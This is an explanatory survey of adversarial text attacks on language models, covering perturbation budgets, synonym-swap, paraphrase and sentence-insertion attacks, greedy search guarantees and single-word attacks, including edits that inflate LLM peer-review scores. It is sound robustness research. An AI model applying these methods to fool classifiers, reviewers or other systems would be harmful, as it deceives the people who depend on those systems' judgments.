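# Word-level and sentence-level perturbation budgets in adversarial attacks on language models, and the effect of scattering edits

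## What an adversarial edit to a text is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, while a person would still judge it as before. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, trace the idea to 2004 and to emails worded to slip past spam filters. It became a large research field about a decade later, after researchers found that tiny changes to the pixels of a picture could fool image classifiers. With a language model, the input is a text, such as a product review or a paragraph with a question attached. The attacker swaps some words, or rewrites or adds a sentence, and the model's output changes. Anyone who tests a model this way has to limit how much text the attacker may change or add, and this limit is called the perturbation budget.

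Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a common formal definition. Let F be the model, X the original text and X_adv the altered one. The altered text is a valid adversarial example if

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest similarity the tester accepts. The similarity score is a stand-in for a human reader, so Jin and colleagues also want people to confirm three things: that they would give the altered text the same label, that it means the same as the original, and that it reads naturally.

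Attacks that add a sentence do not fit this definition, because the new sentence adds meaning. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, use a looser definition, which requires that the altered text stay close to the original in some sense and that a person still be able to give the correct answer from it. Lei and colleagues leave added sentences out of their study on the ground that they change the original meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks large language models used as classifiers, also requires edits to preserve meaning. A tester who wants to compare added sentences with swapped words needs the looser definition, since the strict one excludes added sentences.

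### Why a text cannot move by a tiny amount

A digital image is a grid of numbers, each of which can be changed slightly. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel most increases the model's error. The attacker then shifts all the pixels at once, each by an amount too small to see. The budget for such an attack can simply be the size of the shift.

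Text has no equivalent of that shift. A model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. No word lies one percent of the way from "cold" to "chilly". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a slightly shifted embedding usually does not belong to any real word. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, dealt with this problem when attacking a classifier of film reviews. Their dictionary held 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. They used the gradient to find a direction for the change and searched the dictionary for the word that best matched it, so even the smallest possible edit replaced a whole word.

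In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out that image attacks rely on spreading many small changes where no one will notice them, whereas readers can perceive every change to a text. Replacing every word with a close neighbour doesn't help, because the sentences stop making sense. Changing a single word can also change the meaning abruptly. Deleting "not" from "I will not come back", for example, turns a complaint into a recommendation.

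The number of possible edits also grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each of n words can stay as it is or change to one of k − 1 alternatives, the text has kⁿ versions. A 21-word review with three alternatives for each word has 4²¹ versions, more than four trillion. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, meaning that no one knows an efficient method that works in every case. Practical attacks therefore search only a small part of the space, so a failed attack does not prove that no damaging edit exists.

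### Four edits to one review

Suppose a classifier reads restaurant reviews and predicts a rating from one to five stars. It gives one star to this invented review of 21 words: "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. We waited an hour for the bill. I will not come back." The table shows four ways to attack it, with the changes in italics. These examples illustrate the form of each edit, and it would take an experiment to find out whether any of them would fool a particular model.

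| Attack | The review after the edit | Extent of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms swapped in place | The *broth* was *chilly* and the waiter ignored us. We waited an hour for the *check*. I will not come back. | 3 words replaced, at separate positions |
| One sentence paraphrased | The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. *It took an hour for the bill to reach us.* I will not come back. | 1 sentence replaced, in one block |
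| One sentence added | The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. We waited an hour for the bill. I will not come back. *My cousin once had a perfect evening at a different restaurant.* | 11 words added, in one block |
| Single words inserted | The soup was cold and the waiter *Sunday* ignored us. We waited an hour *lovely* for the bill. I will not come *garden* back. | 3 words added, at separate positions |

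Word-level attacks choose and change individual words, and the standard one is the synonym swap. In a negative film review, Alzantot and colleagues changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier had classified the original as negative with 78.0 percent confidence, but it classified the edited version as positive with 59.8 percent confidence.

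Paraphrasing and adding a sentence are both sentence-level attacks, because the attacker handles a whole sentence as one unit. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) automated paraphrasing with a network that rewrites a sentence into a requested grammatical form. The names for the last two rows come from *AdvCodec* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019), a framework later renamed T3. A concat attack adds one adversarial sentence and leaves the original text unchanged. A scatter attack inserts adversarial tokens at separate positions throughout the text. Wang and colleagues treat concat as a special case of scatter in which the inserted tokens are adjacent and form a sentence.

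A tester setting up any of these attacks chooses the unit of change (a word or a sentence), the amount of change and the position of the edits. The amount might be a count of words, a share of the text or a number of sentences. The edits may be contiguous (in one unbroken block) or scattered, and the tester can enforce this choice with a mask that marks which tokens the attacker may change.

These decisions are easy to confuse. In the table, the added sentence adds 11 new words and the scattered version adds only three. If the added sentence fooled more models, either its length or its position could explain the result. A fair test of position has to hold the unit and the amount fixed.

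### Goals, access and success

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output, such as a five-star rating for a review that complains about cold soup. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do, so changing the rating from one star to two counts as a success. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) notes that the two goals coincide when there are only two labels. On a five-star scale, they can differ a good deal.

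Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker does not have this access. Black-box attackers vary in how much information they get. Jin and colleagues and Alzantot and colleagues give their attackers a lot, letting them send the model as many texts as they like and see the predicted label and confidence score for each. Other black-box attackers never query the target while they search. They build an adversarial text against a model of their own, then try it on the target. If the target also misclassifies it, the attack transfers.

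The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted (targeted) or any wrong output (untargeted). Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attacker edits those 90 so that the model misclassifies 60, including 40 that it gives the attacker's chosen label. The untargeted success rate is 67 percent, the targeted rate is 44 percent, and the model's accuracy on all 100 reviews after the attack is 30 percent.

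An attack's success rate depends on which inputs are counted. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had first classified correctly. Wang and colleagues count every output that differs from the true label as a success. Their untargeted rates appear to include reviews the classifier already got wrong, since the success rate and the remaining accuracy add up to one. One of their classifiers was right on only 70.3 percent of unedited reviews, so by this measure an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 30 percent.

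### The usual datasets and models

Much of the evidence on units and placement comes from two datasets and three models, all of which Wang and colleagues use.

- Yelp reviews are customers' reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Some studies ask the model for one to five stars, others only for positive or negative; in the two-label version that Jin and colleagues attack, the average review has 152 words.
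- SQuAD, from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, is a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, where each answer is a segment of the passage.
- BERT, from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, is a language model that learns from unlabelled text, using the context on both sides of each word, and that needs only one extra output layer to become a classifier or a question-answering system.
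- BiDAF, from *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), is an older question-answering network that represents a passage at the level of characters, words and context and relates it to the question.
- The self-attentive classifier, from Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, reads a text in both directions and learns how much weight to give each word before it predicts a label.

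These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so exact success rates against them are weak evidence of how vulnerable a current chat model is. The rates are more useful for comparing kinds of attack under the same conditions.

### Where the two approaches began

The first adversarial edits to text were word substitutions. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues changed an average of about 9 words in film reviews of about 71 words, and the classifier then got every review wrong. However, the classifier had been trained on these reviews, and the attack ignored meaning and grammar, so the altered reviews were often incoherent. Later attacks by Alzantot and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues used only near-synonyms that fit the sentence.

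Jia and Liang took the other route in 2017. They judged that reliable automatic paraphrasing was too hard, since most edits to a sentence do change its meaning, and decided to leave the passage alone and add a distracting sentence at the end. Their main method, AddSent, works on SQuAD in four steps:

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
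2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers repair the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The attacker then tries the surviving sentences on the model and keeps the most damaging.

Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures how far the predicted answer overlaps with the true one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6 percent of the failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the model had taken its answer from the added sentence. Human readers' scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because people were scored on the worst of up to five versions. They scored 89.2 with a single randomly chosen sentence.

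A synonym swap works when a model's answer changes because of an edit that should not affect it. AddSent exploits a different weakness, which Jia and Liang call overstability. The model misses a change that should matter, and uses a sentence about NBC to answer a question about ABC. A model could improve on one weakness and stay poor on the other, which is a reason to test both.

They also built a cruder attack, AddAny, which appends ten words with no regard for grammar and picks each word by repeatedly querying the model. AddAny chooses its edits word by word but places them in one block, so the unit of change does not determine where the edits go. Across four models it cut average F1 to 6.7, compared with 31.3 for AddSent, but its strength depended heavily on access to the model under attack. Word sequences tuned against the stronger version of BiDAF reduced that model's F1 to 2.7, while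 sequences tuned against a different network, Match-LSTM, reduced it only to 60.9. For AddSent the same two figures were 34.2 and 39.1.

In the last experiment in the paper, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used a new set of fake answers, the retrained model's F1 was only 39.2. It seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the familiar fake answers. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to position alone.

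Both approaches are still used against newer systems. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applies word-level and sentence-level attacks, along with misspellings and other character-level edits, to language models that review scientific papers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses token swaps and injected content against search systems, generative language models and the reward models that score text during training.

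## Choosing the unit and the size of the budget

A limit of 10 percent could mean a tenth of a text's words, sentences or characters, and each permits different attacks. The tester also has to decide how much the edits may damage the text's meaning and fluency, because an attack is much easier if the edited text can be nonsense.

### Counting the edits

The simplest limit is a number of words. Lei and colleagues describe an attack on a text of n words with a list of n numbers, l, in which a zero means that the word stays as it was. The attacker may change at most m words:

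‖l‖₀ ≤ m,

where ‖l‖₀ counts the entries in l that are not zero. An example in *TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software library for building attacks, sets m at 2. Two words is a generous limit for a headline and a tight one for a long review, so many studies report a perturbation rate instead:

perturbation rate = number of changed words ÷ number of words in the text.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, report that two synonym attacks change 17.6 and 23.4 percent of the words in news items that average 39 words. The higher rate is about nine words per item. Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, report rates of roughly 7 to 19 percent on film reviews, news items and questions from Yahoo.

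These figures are averages measured after the attack, so they don't show that the attacker faced any limit. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences, notes that most attacks set no cap on the share of words changed, and that some change every word in a sentence to make sure they succeed. The rate works as a budget only if the tester fixes it in advance. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does this by allowing ⌊pN⌋ edits (pN rounded down) in a text of N tokens, with p at levels such as 5, 30 and 50 percent. Because of the rounding, a text of 15 tokens gets no edits at 5 percent.

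The budget for a paraphrasing attack is usually the share of the text's sentences that it may rewrite. Lei and colleagues allow 20 percent for Yelp reviews and news articles, and 60 percent for emails. This limit does not restrict how much of each sentence may change.

If the attacker adds text, the tester can count the inserted tokens. Jia and Liang's AddAny attack, for example, adds ten words. To turn this count into a rate, the tester must choose whether to divide by the original length or the new length. The choice hardly matters when ten words are added to a 200-word review, since they come to 5 percent of the original length and 4.8 percent of the new length. But thirty words added to a 20-word question come to 150 percent of the original length and 60 percent of the new length.

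Edit distance covers all these operations with one number. Roth and colleagues distinguish two versions. Hamming distance counts replacements only, so it applies to texts of equal length. Levenshtein distance also allows insertions and deletions. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) defines it step by step for two texts S and S′. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both begin with the same character, remove that character from each and continue. Otherwise,

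d(S, S′) = 1 + min{ d(S₂, S′), d(S, S′₂), d(S₂, S′₂) },

where S₂ and S′₂ are the texts without their first characters, and the three options correspond to deleting, inserting and replacing a character. Changing "cold" to "chilly" costs four character edits, while misspelling it as "colld" costs one. Counted in words, each is a single change. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, which researchers often state in edit distance.

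### Limits on meaning and fluency

To limit the change in meaning, most attacks compare the embeddings of words or of whole passages. A model called an encoder gives a passage a single embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, u and v, is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. TextFooler, the synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, requires a similarity of at least 0.5 between the old and new word and about 0.88 between the old and new passage. Chiang and Lee list passage thresholds from 0.7 to 0.98 in other attacks, but these are hard to compare because some attacks encode the whole text and others encode only a 15-word window around the edit. A single swap changes the embedding of a long passage less, so the same threshold is looser when it applies to the whole text. The BAE attack compares each new version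 with the previous version instead of the original, which lets small permitted changes add up.

Lei and colleagues use Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one text must "travel" in embedding space to become the words of the other:

WMD(x, x′) = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ c(i, j).

Here c(i, j) is the distance between word i of the first text and word j of the second, and Tᵢⱼ is how much of word i moves to word j. The minimum is over all ways of moving all of one text onto the other. Lei and colleagues convert the distance to a similarity between 0 and 1 and require at least 0.75. Word order doesn't affect the distance, so "the cook ignored the waiter" and "the waiter ignored the cook" are at distance zero.

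Fluency limits rely on a language model that gives each text x a probability P(x). Lei and colleagues require

|ln P(x) − ln P(x′)| ≤ δ,

with δ = 2 for reviews and news, so the edit may make the text at most about 7.4 times more or less probable. They drop the limit for emails, which contain so many corrupted words that the language model is of no use. Other studies report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

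PPL(x) = exp(−ln P(x) ÷ N).

For a 20-token sentence that keeps its length, δ = 2 allows perplexity to rise by about 10 percent. Such limits can affect the two levels of attack unequally. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared attacks on question answering and found that token-level edits often had very high perplexity, while rewrites of the whole question had much lower perplexity.

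Taken together, these limits define the set of texts that the attacker may use:

B(x) = { x′ : edits(x, x′) ≤ m, Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, |ln P(x) − ln P(x′)| ≤ δ }.

The attack succeeds if it finds a text in B(x) that the model gets wrong. Raising m, lowering ε, or raising δ adds texts to B(x). The quality constraints are therefore as much a part of the budget as the word count, and two attacks with the same m can have very different budgets.

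### One review under four measures

Two attackers might each change 12 words of a 200-word review that has ten sentences of 20 words each. One makes all 12 changes by paraphrasing a single sentence, and the other swaps words for synonyms in every sentence.

| Measure | One paraphrase | Twelve scattered swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 12 | 12 |
| Share of all words | 6% | 6% |
| Share of all sentences | 10% | 100% |
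| Average share of words changed within the edited sentences | 60% | 6% |

Both attacks change the same number of words, but the scattered swaps change ten times as many sentences, and the paraphrase changes ten times as many words in each sentence it edits. A limit of 20 percent of sentences would therefore allow the paraphrase and rule out the swaps, while a limit of 20 percent of the words in any sentence would do the opposite. If both attacks succeeded on the same number of reviews, a tester who measured by sentences could accurately report that the paraphrase achieved the same result with a smaller change, and a tester who measured by words per sentence could report the same of the swaps.

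Limits also convert only approximately from one unit to another. In this review, a limit of 20 percent of sentences lets the attacker edit two sentences, which contain at most 40 of the original words. A limit of 20 percent of words also allows 40 changes, but the attacker can spread them across all ten sentences.

Even the count of 12 words is less certain for the paraphrase than for the swaps, because a synonym replaces a word in the same position, whereas a paraphrase may move words around. "The bill came after an hour" and "After an hour the bill came" contain the same six words. Comparing the sentences position by position gives six changes, but comparing their vocabularies gives none. A tester who counts changed words in paraphrases needs to state how they aligned the two versions.

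### Attacks on automated peer review

*Breaking the Reviewer* shows how much the choice of measure matters with recent language models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1 reviewed machine-learning papers and scored each one from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. The attacker edited the papers to raise the total score. Searching a whole paper for useful edits would take too many queries, so the attacker first had the model review the unedited paper, then edited only the passages that shared wording with the review.

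They tried five attacks. DeepWordBug introduces typos, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation marks into words. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words. StyleAdv rewrites whole sentences in another style, in this case that of the Bible. To measure the size of the edits, the researchers paired each changed sentence with its original and calculated

modification rate = Δ_char(s_clean, s_adv) ÷ ((|s_clean| + |s_adv|) ÷ 2),

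where Δ_char is the number of characters inserted, deleted or substituted, and the denominator is the average length of the two sentences. They measured meaning with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the tokens in two texts. The success rates below are for GPT-4o on a set of 523 conference papers.

| Attack | Unit | Modification rate | BERTScore | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Character | 0.9% | 0.9816 | 90% |
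| PuncAttack | Character | 0.7% | 0.9749 | 87% |
| TextFooler | Word | 7.6% | 0.9885 | 92% |
| BERT-Attack | Word | 13.6% | 0.9828 | 89% |
| StyleAdv | Sentence | 131.2% | 0.8558 | 92% |

The rate can exceed 100 percent because the number of edits can exceed the average length of the two sentences. If an attacker replaces a 50-character sentence with an unrelated one of 150 characters, the change takes up to 150 edits and the average length is 100, so the rate can reach 150 percent. If the software counts each substitution as a deletion plus an insertion, replacing a sentence completely with one of the same length gives a rate of 200 percent. Under either method, a rate of 131 percent means little of the original wording remained in place.

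The formula leaves out unchanged sentences, like the last row of the review example. StyleAdv would score about 131 percent whether it rewrote one sentence of a paper or all of them, so the score doesn't measure what share of the paper changed. By this measure, StyleAdv's edits were 17 times larger than TextFooler's, yet the two attacks had the same success rate against GPT-4o.

The researchers conclude that StyleAdv largely preserves meaning. Its BERTScore of 0.8558 is weak support for that, because the same study found that human reviews of different papers score 0.8468 against each other. Scores for whole reviews and single sentences aren't strictly comparable, but a score this close to that of unrelated reviews doesn't establish that two sentences mean the same thing.

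The success rates also call for caution, because an attack counted as successful if the total score, out of 80, rose by one point. The models ran with some randomness, so the same paper can get different scores on different runs. An attacker who tries dozens of versions and keeps the best will gain some points by luck, which may partly explain why such different attacks did about equally well.

A low modification rate also didn't make an attack hard to notice. In a test, 31 graduate students compared a clean paper with an edited one and either picked the edited one or said they could not tell. Those who chose were right 88 percent of the time for PuncAttack, which had the lowest modification rate. For BERT-Attack, which changed almost 20 times as much, they were right half the time, no better than guessing.

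### What tighter limits did to success rates

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that an attack's success depends on the quality limits. Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that aim to preserve meaning, TextFooler and the synonym attack by Alzantot and colleagues. People rated their agreement that the edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. A grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before in half of TextFooler's texts.

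They then kept TextFooler's search method and tightened its limits. They used human ratings to set the minimum similarity at 0.9 between words and 0.98 between passages, and they rejected any edit in which the grammar checker found a new error. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 13.9 percent on IMDB film reviews and from 93.2 to 5.3 percent on Yelp reviews. On three other datasets it fell by 76 to 87 percentage points.

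Morris and colleagues did not lower any cap on the number of changed words, so the fall in success came entirely from the quality limits. The word-similarity threshold mattered most. When they removed only that threshold, success on Yelp returned to 74.6 percent. Removing only the passage threshold raised it to 22.9 percent, and removing only the grammar check raised it to just 5.8 percent.

The same experiments showed that TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the attack by Alzantot and colleagues because its limits were looser, not because its greedy search was better. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under identical limits on a set of short film reviews, the older method succeeded more often, by 95.0 to 91.1 percent under loose limits and by 12.0 to 10.6 percent under strict ones. TextFooler's search did, however, need far fewer queries to the model.

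Chiang and Lee's later re-evaluation suggests that bad edits can pass even strict automatic limits. They first examined PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary, and classified its 26,600 word replacements in news items. Only 20.2 percent were synonyms for the sense in which the text used the word. About 75 percent were synonyms for some other sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

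Chiang and Lee then tested the filters meant to catch such errors. When they replaced words with antonyms, the passage similarity stayed about as high as it did with true synonyms. Even replacing words with randomly chosen common ones kept the similarity above roughly 0.8. The grammar checker also did poorly, reporting an average of 0.97 errors per text when they had put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form.

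A high word-similarity threshold favours different forms of the same word over real synonyms, and the grammar checker misses many of the resulting mistakes. The strict attack by Morris and colleagues therefore made many edits like "Vote" to "Voted", so some of its remaining successes are invalid too. Strict thresholds also rule out some good synonyms, so the attack's 5 percent success rate doesn't prove that BERT resists 95 percent of valid attacks. The experiments show that the published rates above 80 percent depended on loose limits, but the true rate for valid synonym swaps is still unknown.

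Some papers still cite the older figures. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) describes recent attacks as preserving meaning with success rates that often exceed 90 percent. Others now add a further check, such as *LBA* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to judge whether the edited text keeps its meaning and reads naturally. On film reviews, LBA's attack did best among those compared, but it scored only 66 percent for meaning and 38 percent for fluency.

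### Matching the unit to the threat

A tester should count edits in the unit the real attacker would change, and also limit anything that would spoil the attack for its intended readers.

| Threat | Main unit | Limit to add |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rewords their own text to get past a classifier | Changed words, as a count and a rate | Word and passage similarity, fluency |
| Someone disguises words with typos or symbols | Character edit distance | Whether people can still read the text |
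| Someone has a passage rewritten | Share of sentences, plus the share of words changed within them | Whether people find the same meaning |
| Someone adds text to a document that a system will read | Tokens inserted and number of separate insertions | Whether the correct answer stays the same |

To compare attacks from different rows, the tester should choose one unit for the main limit, usually changed or inserted tokens, and report how many sentences each attack affected.

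A success rate is hard to interpret without the following information:

- **The limit and the amount used.** An average perturbation rate should appear with the maximum, the denominator and the cap, if there was one.
- **The quality limits.** A similarity threshold means little without the encoder, the length of the passage compared and the version it was compared with.
- **The share of successful texts that people accept.** If an attack fools the model on 80 of 100 reviews and people find that 40 of the edited reviews keep their meaning, the test has demonstrated 40 valid successes. The real number could be higher, because a search that rejected the bad edits might have found good ones instead.
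- **The search method and the number of queries.** Ye and colleagues set a separate query budget because real services restrict how often a user can query them. *Searching for an Effective Defender* caps queries at the number of candidates per word times the length of the text. With 50 candidates per word, a 200-word review would allow 10,000 queries.

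## Attacking word by word, and how success grows with the number of words

Most word-level attacks are greedy. They make the most useful single change they can find, then keep it while looking for the next. A typical attack has four steps.

1. Rank the words by influence. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. A white-box attacker can use the gradient instead.
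2. Take the most influential word and list its substitutes, leaving out any that break the limits on meaning and fluency.
3. Try each substitute on the model and keep the one that lowers confidence in the correct label the most.
4. Stop if the model now gives a wrong label. Otherwise move to the next word, and give up once the number of changed words reaches the limit.

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the 21-word soup review a 90 percent probability of being negative (the numbers here are invented). Deleting "ignored" lowers the probability to 62 percent, deleting "cold" lowers it to 70 percent, and deleting any other word lowers it less. The attack starts with "ignored" and tries "neglected", which gives 84 percent, and "overlooked", which gives 71 percent. It keeps "overlooked" and moves on to "cold", where "chilly" gives 58 percent and "cool" gives 44 percent. The label flips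 after two changes, or 9.5 percent of the words. A budget of 5 percent would have allowed only one change, and the attack would have failed.

### Choosing the best set of words

Lei and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let T_l(x) be the text after the replacements recorded in the list l, V the step that turns words into embeddings, and C_y the model's score for the label y that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

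l* = arg max C_y(V(T_l(x))), subject to ‖l‖₀ ≤ m.

The same problem can be put in terms of positions. For a set S of positions, let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only the words in S. The attacker then wants the set of at most m positions with the largest f(S). (Some attacks replace the fixed limit with a penalty on changed positions, which works like a mask.)

Lei and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, the list 3, 5, 8 and 14 can reach a target of 17, because 3 + 14 = 17. They turn this into an attack by giving each word one of the numbers as its embedding and one substitute with an embedding of zero. The attacker then chooses which numbers stay in the sum, and the sum closest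 to 17 scores best. Because this scoring rule is very simple, the difficulty comes from the number of combinations and would remain even if neural networks were easy to analyse.

One shortcut is to assume that the score changes linearly with the embeddings. Each substitution then changes the score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other edits, so the attacker can pick the m most useful ones. This is fast but often inaccurate, because a word and its synonym can lie far apart in embedding space.

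### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search allows for some interaction between words, since it measures each change on top of the earlier ones. It has a mathematical guarantee if f is submodular, which means that changes have diminishing returns. Formally, for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any position i outside T,

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T).

Being allowed to change one more word therefore helps most when the attacker has changed few others. It never lowers f, because the attacker can leave the word unchanged. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy search on functions with these two properties achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest possible gain.

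The argument is short. At any point in the search, adding all m of the best positions would close the remaining gap to the best score. Because returns diminish, at least one of them must close 1/m of the gap on its own. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap, and after m steps the remaining share is at most

(1 − 1/m)ᵐ ≤ 1/e ≈ 37 percent.

This guarantee applies to the score, so it doesn't mean that greedy search finds 63 percent of the successful attacks. Suppose the label flips at a score of 0.5, the original text scores 0.1 and the best possible edit scores 0.7. The guarantee ensures a score of only about 0.48, too low to flip the label. The guarantee also assumes that each step finds the true value of f, which can require changing earlier substitutes, but ordinary greedy attacks leave them in place.

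Without submodularity, greedy search can do much worse. For example, two changes might have no effect separately but together raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9, while a third change raises it to 0.2 and adds nothing to the others. With a budget of two words, greedy search takes the third change first and finishes at 0.2.

Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two kinds of network, both under narrow conditions. The first is a simplified convolutional network, which scans a text a few words at a time with a set of filters and keeps only each filter's strongest response. Once one edit has raised that response, an edit to a different window helps only if it raises the response further, so returns diminish. The proof requires non-overlapping windows, non-negative output weights, and no softmax layer or dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network). It also considers only substitutes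 that lower no filter's response, whereas many real synonyms would presumably raise some responses and lower others.

The other network is recurrent. It reads the words in order and updates a memory, called the hidden state, after each one. Here the hidden state must be a single number, the weights on it must be positive, and the function that updates it must flatten as its input rises. Common choices do not fully meet the last condition, since ReLU never flattens in this way and sigmoid and tanh do so only for positive inputs.

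Even the models Lei and colleagues tested don't meet these conditions. Their convolutional classifier used dropout while making predictions, and their LSTM, a recurrent classifier, had 512 hidden units. The theorems also don't cover transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and current chat models. In a transformer, attention makes each token's influence depend on the other tokens, so one edit can make another more effective. Greedy search may still work well in practice. In the comparison by Morris and colleagues described earlier, it came within four percentage points of a slower search under the same limits.

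### Success at 5 and 20 percent of words

Lei and colleagues compared three ways of choosing words under the same quality limits, with the sentence-paraphrasing step of their full attack turned off. The standard greedy method tries replacements on the model and changes one word at a time. The gradient method uses the straight-line shortcut. Their own method, gradient-guided greedy search, uses the gradient to find the five most influential words. It then tries combinations of their substitutes, keeps the best one, and repeats. With three substitutes per word, plus the option of keeping the original, each round would cover 4⁵ = 1,024 versions of the text. The table shows success rates against the convolutional classifier when the attacker could change 5 or 20 percent of the words.

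| Search method | News, 5% | News, 20% | Spam filter, 5% | Spam filter, 20% | Yelp, 5% | Yelp, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9.9% | 12.8% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Standard greedy | 26.2% | 28.4% | 5.1% | 24.9% | 12.7% | 45.0% |
| Gradient-guided greedy | 39.7% | 45.4% | 12.9% | 45.3% | 20.7% | 55.9% |

Quadrupling the budget multiplied the success rate of the gradient-guided method by 3.5 on emails, 2.7 on Yelp reviews and only 1.1 on news. On emails, the success rate of standard greedy search rose almost fivefold. These gains are consistent with diminishing returns, which concern the score for a single text. An attack succeeds only when that score crosses a threshold, so if many texts need several changes to cross it, success rates can rise slowly at first and then quickly.

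The search method mattered as much as the budget. On news, the gradient-guided method achieved more with 5 percent of the words than either other method did with 20 percent. Part of its lead may be specific to this classifier, whose score varied at random because of the dropout. Lei and colleagues suggest that the effect of replacing one word was hard to distinguish from this noise, while the effect of replacing five was clearer. The target model mattered too. Changing 10 percent of the words fooled the LSTM on only about 5 percent of Yelp reviews.

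### Attacks that need only one word

Many successful attacks stop after a single change. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) counted the successful attacks on BERT that had changed only one word. They used news items averaging 43 words and film reviews averaging 32, so one word was about 2 or 3 percent of the text. Multiplying their counts by the overall success rates gives the share of all attacked texts on which each method succeeded by changing one word.

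| Attack | News, any number of words | News, one word | Film reviews, any number of words | Film reviews, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 11.1% | 72.4% | 35.6% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 6.9% | 41.3% | 27.5% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 32.6% | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 82.7% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

On film reviews, about half of TextFooler's successful attacks and two-thirds of CLARE's, which take substitutes from a language model, needed to change only one word. The last row shows an attack that Xu and colleagues designed to change exactly one word. They tested it on four datasets with two classifiers each. It succeeded on at least 73 percent of texts in all eight tests, and in four of them it did better than every attack that could change several words.

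SP-Attack relies on words that work against many texts. Xu and colleagues define the flip capability of a word w as

κ(w) = texts whose label w can flip ÷ texts the model classifies correctly,

where w may replace any one word in the text. Testing every word in every position of every text took 197 GPU-hours for the news classifier and 115 for the film reviews. On news, 95 percent of the vocabulary could flip at least 6.5 percent of the texts, and the most powerful 0.1 percent of words could each flip 38.7 percent or more. On film reviews the same two figures were 12.4 and 49.4 percent.

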